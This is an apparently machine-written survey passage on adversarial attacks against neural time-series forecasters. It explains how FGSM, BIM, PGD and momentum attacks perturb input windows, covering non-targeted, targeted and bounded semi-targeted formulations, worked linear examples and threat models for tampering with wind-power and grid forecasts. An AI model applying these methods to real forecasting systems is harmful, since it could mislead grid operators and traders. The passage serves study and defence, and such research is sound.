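# Adversarial attacks on time-series forecasting models: targeted and non-targeted formulations and how they are evaluated

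## The forecasting model, the attacker and the error measures

Time-series forecasting means predicting the next values of a quantity from its recent past, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's meter readings. Neural networks now do much of this forecasting, and a small, carefully computed change to their input can change their output a great deal. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. An adversarial attack on a forecasting model exploits it by altering some of the past values used to make the forecast. The changes are small enough to pass for ordinary noise, but they move the forecast away from what will really happen or toward something the attacker has chosen. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking time-series models in real time, traces how such methods spread from images to time series. Many of the algorithms needed little change. Judging whether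 they work is harder, because a forecast is a sequence of real numbers and has no class label to check.

### Windows and standardised values

The data form a table with one row per time step and one column per variable. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual way of turning this table into inputs and outputs. In a series with $T$ rows and $D$ variables, the first $L$ rows form a lookback window, which is the model's input, and the next $H$ rows form the true future that the model should predict. $H$ is called the horizon. Moving both windows down one row at a time until they reach the end of the table yields $N = T - L - H + 1$ pairs, so ten rows with $L = 4$ and $H = 2$ give five. With the common choice $L = H = 96$ and seven variables, each input and each forecast contains 672 numbers.

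Neighbouring windows share all but one of their rows, so a single reading appears in up to $L$ inputs. An attack that treats each window separately can therefore assign conflicting values to the same reading.

Before training, researchers standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *LagNet* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the normal practice of computing both statistics on the training data only and reusing them on the test data, so that no information about the test period leaks into the model. *LagNet* and *FreqLite* (2026) both compute errors on this standardised scale, so a mean absolute error of 0.4 means that the forecast misses by 0.4 training standard deviations on average. If a transformer's oil temperature had a standard deviation of 8 °C (an invented figure), that would be 3.2 °C. Without a common scale, variables with larger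 numerical ranges would dominate the average error.

An error figure can be interpreted only if the preprocessing is known. *MORA* (2026) normalises two groups of datasets by different conventions, so absolute errors cannot be compared between the groups. The attacker's budget is similarly ambiguous, since 0.1 could mean a tenth of a standard deviation or, as in Su and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the reading's own magnitude.

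Many recent models also apply a second normalisation inside the network, called reversible instance normalisation. The model subtracts the window's own mean, divides by the window's own spread, forecasts, and then undoes both steps. Choi, Le and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting*. If an attacker adds a constant $c$ to every past value of a variable, the subtraction removes it and the last step puts it back, so the forecast for that variable moves by exactly $c$. The attacker can therefore influence the forecast without knowing the network's weights, and a more sophisticated attack has to do better than this constant shift.

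### The models and the benchmarks

The simplest forecaster under attack is linear, which Yu and colleagues write for a single variable as $f(x) = Wx + b$, where $W$ is an $H \times L$ matrix. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the forecast by exactly $W\delta$, whatever the input was. DLinear, the usual example, splits the window into a trend and a seasonal part and applies a separate linear map to each. Recurrent networks, of which the long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best known, process the series in order and update an internal state at each step. Convolutional networks slide small filters along the series. Transformers use attention, which weighs the parts of the input against one another. PatchTST applies attention to short segments of the window, and iTransformer applies it to whole variables.

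These model types forecast about equally well. The five published models in Yu and colleagues' comparison had mean squared errors between 0.422 and 0.516, averaged over four horizons on one standard dataset, with DLinear in the middle at 0.463. Attack papers therefore tend to test several types. Su and colleagues used one recurrent, one convolutional, one transformer and one fully connected model. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used PatchTST and DLinear.

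To find where a model is sensitive, an attacker needs the derivative of each forecast step with respect to each past value, $\partial f_h / \partial x_\ell$, because models with similar accuracy may differ in sensitivity. Yu and colleagues averaged these derivatives over test windows for linear, fully connected and transformer models. They found diagonal bands, meaning that values at certain fixed lags matter repeatedly, and in several cases strong responses to the newest observations. They wanted to design a better forecaster, but gradient-based attacks use the same derivatives.

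The test data come from a small set of public benchmarks. According to Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Informer, an early transformer for long forecasts, established the protocol of using a few datasets, horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and errors averaged over all windows. ETT records oil temperature and six load measurements from electricity transformers. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that the ETT transformers are in two regions of China, that Electricity covers 321 clients, and that Traffic comes from 862 freeway detectors around San Francisco. The sizes and clean iTransformer errors below are from Yu and colleagues. The errors are for a lookback of 96 and are averaged over the four horizons.

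| Dataset | Variables | Interval | Time steps | Clean MSE | Clean MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 0.454 | 0.448 |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 0.383 | 0.407 |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 0.407 | 0.410 |
| ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 0.258 | 0.278 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
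| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 0.428 | 0.282 |

Even these clean figures depend on the evaluation protocol. Choi and colleagues quote a mean squared error of 0.162 for iTransformer on Electricity, from a protocol that picks the best lookback among 96, 336 and 512 steps.

### The perturbation and the attacker's access

An attacker replaces the window $x$ with $x + \delta$. The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry for each of the $L \times D$ input values, and the model returns the attacked forecast $f(x + \delta)$ in place of the clean forecast $f(x)$. A budget $\varepsilon$ keeps $\delta$ small, and "small" can mean at least three things:

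$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of non-zero } \delta_i.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the changes, and L0 (strictly speaking not a norm) counts how many values the attacker changed. If the attacker raises three of 672 values by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is 0.1, the L2 norm is about 0.17 and the L0 count is 3. If the attacker raises all 672 values by 0.1, L-infinity stays at 0.1 but L2 grows to about 2.6. An L2 budget of 0.25 spread evenly over the window allows a change of less than 0.01 per value. Attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore be very different if the papers use different norms. Su and colleagues describe L-infinity as the most common choice.

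An attack depends on what the attacker knows as well as on what the attacker may change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system. For forecasting, the most important knowledge is the model's parameters, which let the attacker compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the resulting forecasts. NIST places a range of gray-box attackers in between. They may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

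An attacker without access to the victim's model can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on their own surrogate model and then applying it to the victim's. Su and colleagues used each of their four models as the surrogate in turn, so each dataset gives four white-box results and twelve transfer results, which they call black-box. By NIST's definitions, the transfer results look closer to gray-box, because the surrogate and victim share training data that a real outsider might not have. White-box results describe a worst case, which NIST gives as the main reason for studying them. No level of access includes the true future values, which don't exist yet at the time of the attack. Experiments on recorded data can still use those values, as Su and colleagues do in their objective.

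All of these attacks change the model's input but not the trained model. NIST calls them evasion attacks, as opposed to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. A backdoor attack combines the two, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the planted behaviour. It therefore requires influence over training, whereas evasion requires only access to the incoming data. Backdoors in multivariate forecasters are studied in a separate literature, in which *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) proposes a defence.

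### Who could alter the inputs, and why

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) considers how an attacker could tamper with a forecasting model's inputs in the power sector. Wind power models often take weather forecasts or satellite images as input, frequently from public sources that hackers could corrupt. The paper adds that private data is also vulnerable, since a seller in an energy data market could slip tampered data into a buyer's forecasting system. Anyone who controls a meter can also misreport its readings.

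The kind of attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A saboteur who wants to destabilise a power grid may be satisfied with any large error. An electricity trader would prefer a plausible error in a known direction, because an implausible forecast is likely to be checked and a random error is hard to trade on. Heinrich and colleagues describe these attacks as risks, not as recorded events.

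One recent case concerns suspected tampering with input data for money. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with airport police about possible interference with a temperature sensor at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport (NPR, 2026). Users of the betting platform Polymarket had twice that month won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) put the betting at more than double the typical volume. The bets depended on the recorded temperature, and these reports don't suggest that a forecasting model was the target. If the suspicion is right, though, someone with a stake in a public sensor's readings managed to change them.

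### Mean absolute error and mean squared error

Two averages measure how far a forecast $\hat{y}$ lies from a reference sequence $r$. For one window,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D} |\hat{y}_{h,d} - r_{h,d}|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D} (\hat{y}_{h,d} - r_{h,d})^2.$$

A benchmark figure averages these again over all test windows. The MAE is in standard deviations and the MSE in squared standard deviations, so an MSE of 0.4 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.63, the square root. Squaring also gives large misses more weight. An invented example with one variable and four steps shows how much this can matter, with the true future as the reference:

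| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| Clean forecast | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Attacked forecast A | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Attacked forecast B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Forecast A follows the shape of the true future but is 0.3 too high at every step. Attack B leaves three steps of the clean forecast unchanged and makes the fourth badly wrong. Both have the same MAE, but B's MSE is more than twice as high. Errors in real forecasts are also uneven. If all errors had the same size, the MSE would equal the square of the MAE. For iTransformer on Traffic, the squared MAE is about 0.08 but the MSE is 0.428, so a minority of large errors must account for much of the MSE even without an attack.

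Neither number can be interpreted without knowing which sequence the forecast was compared with. If the attacker had wanted the sequence in row A, forecast A would have zero error against that target and the attack would be a complete success, although the forecast is three times as far from the truth as the clean one. Averaging over windows loses further information because, as Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto point out, windows with abrupt shifts or outliers produce much larger errors than the rest, and a pooled average conceals the difference.

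### Why there is no label to flip

A classifier assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes, and a decision boundary separates inputs with different labels. An attack succeeds if it pushes the input across the boundary. Researchers can therefore report a success rate, and the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, as Feng and colleagues note.

A forecaster has no such boundary. With the linear model, half the perturbation produces half the change in the forecast, and the output never switches from right to wrong, since even the clean forecast differs from the true future. The success of an attack is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls an attack successful has to say how small a change would have counted as failure.

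Su and colleagues' formal definition of an adversarial perturbation stipulates one threshold for acceptable error on the clean input and another, at least as high, for unacceptable error on the perturbed input. In practice, they explain, they train the model to make the first error small and optimise the perturbation to make the second large. They report their results as average errors and percentage increases. A threshold with practical meaning would have to depend on how the forecast is used. For example, it could be the error at which a grid operator runs short of reserve power.

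Targeted attacks have the same problem. A classifier either outputs the class the attacker chose or it does not, but a forecast of 672 real numbers will practically never match a chosen sequence exactly, so success can only be measured as a distance. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that the two categories of attack on classifiers, those seeking any wrong label and those seeking a particular one, do not simply carry over to regression. They sort attacks by what the attacker optimises: the largest possible error, the largest error within set bounds, or the smallest distance to a chosen sequence.

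## Maximising the forecast error: non-targeted attacks

A non-targeted attacker wants the largest possible forecast error and does not mind what form it takes. For a lookback window $x$, a forecaster $f$ and a reference sequence $r$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

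where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, most often the MSE. Training is the reverse problem. It holds the data fixed and changes the parameters until the loss is small, whereas the attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the data until the loss is large. The software that trains a network can therefore also compute the gradient that the attacker needs. According to Su and colleagues, the first attacks on forecasters were image attacks with a new input and a new loss, the MSE in place of the cross-entropy that classifiers use.

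Finding the exact maximum for a large network is impractical, so the standard methods follow the gradient uphill. They differ mainly in how many steps they take and where they start.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for image classifiers, takes a single step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $\delta = 0$. A small perturbation raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, and each term of this sum is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as $g_i$. This gives

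$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), r\big).$$

The method uses only the signs of the gradient, so all inputs with a nonzero gradient change by the same amount, regardless of how much they influence the loss. Inputs with a gradient of exactly zero don't change. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but $g$ describes the loss only near the clean input, and a step of size $\varepsilon$ may go well beyond that region.

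The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^k), r)\big)\Big), \qquad \delta^0 = 0.$$

Clipping sets any entry of the perturbation above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and any entry below $-\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. Unlike FGSM, which takes a single step, BIM can reverse the direction in which it changes an entry if the gradient changes sign between steps.

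Projected gradient descent (PGD), which performs gradient ascent here, uses the same update from a random starting point, with each $\delta^0_i$ uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The random start helps the attacker avoid a poor local maximum close to the clean input. Authors do not always use these names consistently. Heinrich and colleagues used the name PGD for a version without the random start, which is BIM by Su and colleagues' definitions. They omitted the random start because it had made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

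Momentum FGSM, from Dong and colleagues, keeps a running sum of past gradients and follows the sign of the sum:

$$m^{k+1} = \mu\, m^k + \frac{g^k}{\|g^k\|_1}, \qquad \delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m^{k+1})\big),$$

where $g^k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $m^0 = 0$. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, gives each new gradient equal weight whatever its size, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The aim is a steadier direction that depends less on the quirks of one model and so transfers better to others.

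In *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared momentum FGSM with FGSM on an LSTM that forecasts wind power. Momentum FGSM caused larger errors with smaller perturbations, both in the white-box setting and when they computed the perturbation on a substitute recurrent network. One would expect smaller perturbations from many short steps that partly cancel. Min and colleagues argue that momentum keeps the perturbation smooth over time, but Su and colleagues, who plotted momentum FGSM perturbations on traffic data, describe them as chaotic and very different from one surrogate model to the next.

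The step schedule can matter more than the choice of method. Su and colleagues used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ for BIM and momentum FGSM. In a white-box test on TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, using the Traffic data and a separate perturbation for each window, both methods and FGSM raised the MSE by 85.88%. This would happen if the gradient signs hardly changed between steps, because ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ in one direction add up to FGSM's single step. The increases are far smaller when overlapping windows have to share one perturbation.

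PGD raised the MSE by only 59.57%, although Su and colleagues introduce it as stronger than BIM. The schedule probably explains this too. Each entry can move a total distance of $\varepsilon$, so one that starts at $-0.6\varepsilon$ and moves up throughout ends at $0.4\varepsilon$, short of the limit of $\varepsilon$. Averaged over random starts, the final change is $0.75\varepsilon$. More steps, or longer ones, would remove this shortfall.

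### A linear example

Take a linear forecaster that predicts two steps of one variable from three past values, with the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the clean forecast is 0.05 too high at the first step and 0.02 too low at the second, so the errors are $e = (0.05, -0.02)$. The gradient of the MSE with respect to the input is $\tfrac{2}{H} W^\top e$, which for $H = 2$ is simply $W^\top e$:

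$$\begin{aligned}
0.6 \times 0.05 - 0.5 \times 0.02 &= 0.020\\
0.3 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.02 &= 0.009\\
0.1 \times 0.05 - 0.2 \times 0.02 &= 0.001
\end{aligned}$$

All three gradient entries are positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.1 to every past value. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, so both outputs also rise by 0.1, and the errors become $+0.15$ and $+0.08$. The MAE slightly more than triples, from 0.035 to 0.115, and the MSE increases about tenfold, from 0.00145 to 0.01445. Because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, the third input changes as much as the first, even though its gradient is a twentieth as large.

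No other perturbation within the budget does better here, but the attacker hardly needed a gradient to find it, since it shifts the whole window by a constant. Gradients become useful when the weights have mixed signs. With weights $(0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$, which also sum to 1, a constant shift of 0.1 still moves the output by 0.1, but raising the first two inputs by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 moves it by 0.14.

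FGSM does badly when the clean errors cancel. With the original weights and clean errors of $+0.02$ and $-0.02$, the gradient is $(0.002, 0, -0.002)$, so FGSM raises the first input, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The errors become 0.07 and 0.01, with an MSE of 0.0025. Raising all three inputs would have given an MSE of 0.0104.

BIM with steps of 0.01 starts in the same direction, but by the third step all three gradients are positive. The MSE is about 0.0088 after ten steps and reaches its maximum after four more. Long forecasts normally have errors of mixed sign, so the difference between one step and several can appear even in a linear model and is not due only to curved loss surfaces.

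### Which sequence to move away from

The calculation above used the true future as the reference, which a real attacker does not have. The attacker can instead use the clean forecast, which anyone with the model can compute, and try to move the attacked forecast as far from it as possible. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the clean forecast to test pretrained forecasters because an attacker would not have the true future.

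With squared error this substitution has an awkward consequence. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at $x + \delta$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{2}{HD}\, J^\top \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero for every model and every window. FGSM therefore returns no perturbation, BIM stays at its starting point, and momentum FGSM divides zero by zero. Switching to absolute error does not help, because common software sets its derivative at zero to zero. PGD works because its random start changes the forecast slightly, creating a difference that the gradient steps can enlarge. Heinrich and colleagues could omit the random start only because they measured the error against the true future.

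*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) assumes an attacker without the true future and applies FGSM, BIM and PGD to the pretrained forecaster TimesFM. The effect grew from FGSM to PGD. If FGSM had any effect, the attack must have used a reference other than the clean forecast or started from a perturbed input, because the squared distance to the clean forecast has zero gradient at the unperturbed input.

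A random start solves the problem of the missing gradient, but the attacker still doesn't know which way to push the forecast. In the linear example, PGD ends either 0.1 above or 0.1 below the clean forecast, depending on where it began, and both results score equally when the clean forecast is the reference. Measured against the true future, the higher forecast has the MAE of 0.115 found above, while the lower one has errors of $-0.05$ and $-0.12$, an MAE of 0.085. If the clean forecast had been 0.3 too high at both steps, pushing it down would have made it more accurate. An attack that uses the true future therefore gives an upper estimate of how much a real attacker could reduce the forecast's accuracy.

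### The first experiments on multivariate forecasters

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, applied FGSM and BIM to a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, all trained for forecasting. They knew of no earlier study of this kind. Each network predicted a single value.

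The first experiment used almost four years of electricity measurements from one household, with seven variables and the minute readings converted to hourly ones. The models forecast the household's active power from 14 past steps. They were trained on the first three years and tested on the last. In the second experiment, the models predicted Google's next opening share price from 60 days of prices and trading volumes, with the latest 30% of five years of data as the test set.

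Both attacks had a budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The results are increases in the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, relative to the same model without an attack:

| Data | Attack | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | FGSM | 19.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Household power | BIM | 25.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Google shares | FGSM | 16.0% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
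| Google shares | BIM | 35.2% | 27.2% | 28.9% |

BIM raised the forecast error more in every case, and the CNN was the most sensitive model. The percentage increases would be larger if measured in MSE. An RMSE increase of 25.9%, for example, is an MSE increase of about 59%.

Some individual forecasts changed much more than the average. At one hour, FGSM lowered the CNN's clean forecast from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW, and BIM lowered it to 0.37 kW. At another hour, BIM raised a forecast from 4.51 kW to 6.94 kW. A utility that relied on these forecasts would generate too little power at the first hour and too much at the second.

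Mode and Hoque also found that BIM's perturbed series stayed closer to the originals than FGSM's did. A simple explanation is that BIM's 200 steps of 0.001 reach the limit of 0.2 only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. When they raised the limit, forecast errors kept growing under BIM but rose little under FGSM, as one would expect if the gradient's signs at the clean input often differ from its signs further away.

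Perturbations computed on one network also transferred to the other two, raising their RMSE by 6.6% to 18.7% on the power data and by 11.1% to 24.1% on the share data. Those computed on the CNN transferred best. Su and colleagues found much less transfer in their TimesNet test. The FGSM perturbations that raised TimesNet's own MSE by 86% changed the MSE of three other models by $+1.49\%$, $+2.04\%$ and $-3.03\%$. Mode and Hoque's networks were small and predicted one value each, whereas Su and colleagues' models had very different architectures and predicted 96 steps of 862 variables. Simple models trained on the same task may share more weaknesses.

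Mode and Hoque's formulas use the predicted value $\hat F$ as the reference, which would make the gradient vanish if $\hat F$ were the clean forecast. They also call $\hat F$ the correct label, so the experiments presumably used the observed values. The printed BIM algorithm adds each step to the original series rather than the current one. This is probably a misprint, because taken literally it would never change an input by more than 0.001. The budget of 0.2 may also be larger than it sounds. The data shown are normalised, and if the scale runs from 0 to 1, the budget is a fifth of a variable's full range.

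Later experiments also used FGSM and BIM. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) extended FGSM to multivariate data and used both attacks against LSTM forecasters before testing defences.

### Absolute error and a learned direction

Most later variants keep the sign step and change the objective it maximises. Feng and colleagues mention a version of BIM that penalises perturbations that are not smooth, and complain that most designs still come from image research. Their own attack is targeted and uses a loss based on frequencies. The Adversarial Time Series Generator (ATSG), from *Small perturbations are enough* (2022), makes a smaller change. Su and colleagues describe it as FGSM with the mean absolute error as its loss.

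With a single output the change makes no difference, because both losses give gradients of the same sign. With several outputs it can, because the squared-error gradient weights each forecast step by the size of its error, while the absolute-error gradient uses only whether the forecast is too high or too low. In the linear example with errors of $+0.05$ and $-0.02$, the two steps now have equal weight. The gradient becomes $(0.05, 0, -0.05)$, and the attack ends with errors of 0.10 and 0.01. Its MAE of 0.055 is less than half of what FGSM achieved with squared error, so attacking the MAE is not always the best way to raise it. On TimesNet, however, ATSG was stronger, raising the MSE by 103.66% compared with FGSM's 85.88%.

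When the model has a single output, an attacker using FGSM needs to know only whether the clean forecast is above or below the true value. If $y$ is the true value, the gradient of the squared error is $2\,(f(x) - y)\,\nabla f(x)$. The true value affects only the sign and scale of this gradient, and FGSM discards the scale. The attack then pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing error.

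Jiao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Gradient-Based Wind Power Forecasting Attack Method Considering Point and Direction Selection*, train a model to predict whether to push the forecast up or down. Su and colleagues call this the attack direction judgment method (ADJM) and give its loss as $\lambda \hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the forecast and $\lambda$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A support vector machine classifier predicts $\lambda$ for each window, and a second one selects which windows to attack. The loss contains no reference sequence, so its gradient does not vanish at zero perturbation. On two public wind power datasets and nine forecasting models, the attack raised the mean absolute percentage error by about 9% on average compared with earlier gradient attacks, while attacking fewer samples.

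ADJM was also the strongest attack in the TimesNet test, raising MSE by 105.25%. FGSM did worse even though its loss used the true future values. This is probably because the errors over a 96-step forecast have mixed signs and partly cancel in FGSM's gradient, as they did in the small linear case, whereas ADJM pushes every forecast step in the same direction.

An attacker can also choose the direction of the forecast error in advance. Min and colleagues maximise $\gamma f(x+\delta)$ in their momentum attack, with $\gamma = 1$ to inflate the wind power forecast and $\gamma = -1$ to reduce it. *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses the same objective but changes only the inputs with the largest gradients. Both attacks are semi-targeted in Heinrich and colleagues' terms because the attacker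 chooses the direction of the error.

An attack can also select which time steps to perturb. *INTARG* applies FGSM, BIM or a momentum variant to power forecasts in real time, at fewer than 10% of time steps, and reports errors up to 2.42 times as high on those steps. It attacks when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide, which it treats as a sign of confidence. A wide interval ordinarily means uncertainty, so the forecasts at those steps may have been worse than average even before the attack.

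### Random noise as the minimum standard

Any change to the input is likely to disturb a forecast somewhat, so an attack should at least beat random noise of the same size. Heinrich and colleagues use such noise as a deliberately weak baseline. They draw random values, rescale them to the perturbation budget and clip the result to the valid range of the data, which requires no knowledge of the model. In a stronger version, the attacker draws many candidates and keeps the one that most increases the error. This requires a forecast for each candidate and a reference to measure the error against.

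In the first linear example, independent uniform noise between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ gives an expected MSE of about 0.0029, twice the clean value. FGSM reached ten times the clean value with the same limit. The gap widens as the window gets longer, because random changes mostly cancel while coordinated ones add up. For a forecaster that averages 96 past values, shifting every value by 0.1 in the same direction moves the output by 0.1, whereas uniform noise with the same limit typically moves it by about 0.006.

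Using the gradient also helped in Su and colleagues' TimesNet test, where Bayesian optimisation, which uses no gradients, raised the MSE by only 0.38%. Mode and Hoque compared their attacks only with clean forecasts. Their budget was large and their windows were as short as 14 steps, so noise alone could account for part of the 11% to 20% rise in error under FGSM on the household data.

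## Moving the forecast toward a chosen sequence: targeted attacks

A non-targeted attacker accepts whatever error the gradient produces. An attacker who wants a particular forecast, such as a dip in tomorrow's electricity demand, first writes down a target sequence $y'$ with one value for every forecast step and variable. The task is then to find the perturbation that brings the model's output closest to it:

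$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, posed the problem of moving a linear autoregressive model's forecast toward a chosen sequence. These models predict each value as a weighted sum of the values before it. They called this an attractive attack and its opposite a repulsive one. Despite the paper's title, their attacker changes only the past values that a fixed model reads, so this would be an evasion attack under NIST's definitions. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, present their later work as the first on such targeted attacks.

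### One formula for both kinds of attack

FGSM needs two changes to become a targeted attack. The target replaces the true future in the loss, and the step goes down the gradient instead of up:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y')\big).$$

The same two changes turn BIM and PGD into targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues write both kinds of attack as a single problem with a sign $\sigma$ and a reference sequence $r$:

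$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \sigma \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, r\big), \qquad \sigma \in \{+1, -1\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. With $\sigma = +1$ the attack is non-targeted and $r$ is the true future or the clean forecast. With $\sigma = -1$ it is targeted and $r$ is the target sequence. The PGD step is the same in both cases, where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ moves the result back inside the budget:

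$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sigma\, \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^k), r)\big)\Big).$$

Reversing the sign is useful only if the reference also changes. If $r$ is still the clean forecast, the best perturbation is zero, and if $r$ is the true future, the perturbation makes the forecast more accurate.

A targeted attacker avoids two difficulties of the non-targeted case. The target replaces the unknown true future, and the gradient is normally nonzero at the clean input because the clean forecast differs from the target. FGSM and BIM therefore work without a random start.

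For a linear forecaster and squared error, the targeted problem is also easier to solve than the non-targeted one. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of $\delta$, so an attacker who keeps reducing it within the budget reaches the best possible attack. Alfeld and colleagues computed this attack exactly with standard quadratic programming software. A non-targeted attacker has to maximize the loss instead. Its maximum within the budget is at a corner, where every input has changed by exactly $\varepsilon$, but several corners may be local maxima. The minimum that a targeted attacker needs can lie anywhere within the budget, so a method that always uses the full budget is poorly suited to finding it.

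### Large errors within bounds

Between the two lies the semi-targeted attack, the third category in the division by Heinrich and colleagues. It maximises the error while the forecast satisfies conditions that the attacker has set:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \le 0, \quad C_j\big(f(x+\delta)\big) = 0.$$

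Here $y$ is the true future, and each $C$ is a condition on the attacked forecast. This category exists because a non-targeted attacker can't control how bad the forecast becomes and so risks being detected. For example, a wind farm's operators would presumably notice a forecast above the farm's installed capacity. Bounds let the attacker do as much damage as possible with a forecast that still looks normal.

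In their experiments the conditions are a lower bound $a_h$ and an upper bound $b_h$ for each forecast step. PGD cannot handle such conditions directly, because its projection limits the input and the bounds apply to the output. Heinrich and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{[a,b]}\big(f(x+\delta)\big).$$

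The term $\mathcal{L}_{[a,b]}$ is zero when the forecast lies between the bounds and grows as the forecast moves further outside them. The weight $\lambda$ was 1000 in all the experiments.

A hypothetical example with one output shows why the weight $\lambda$ has to be large. Suppose the true value is 0.3, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.7, and both terms are squared errors. The attacker wants the forecast to stop at 0.7. If the forecast exceeds this bound by $v$, the objective is $(0.4+v)^2 - \lambda v^2$, which is largest at $v = 0.4/(\lambda - 1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the optimal forecast is 1.1, far outside the bounds, but with $\lambda = 1000$ it exceeds the upper bound by only 0.0004.

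A semi-targeted attack becomes non-targeted if its bounds are so wide that they never take effect, and targeted if the lower and upper bounds coincide, because only one sequence then satisfies them. It also behaves like a targeted attack if the perturbation budget is too small to bring the forecast inside the bounds. The penalty for violating the bounds then outweighs the rest of the objective, and PGD mostly pulls the forecast toward the nearest bound.

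### Overshooting a nearby target

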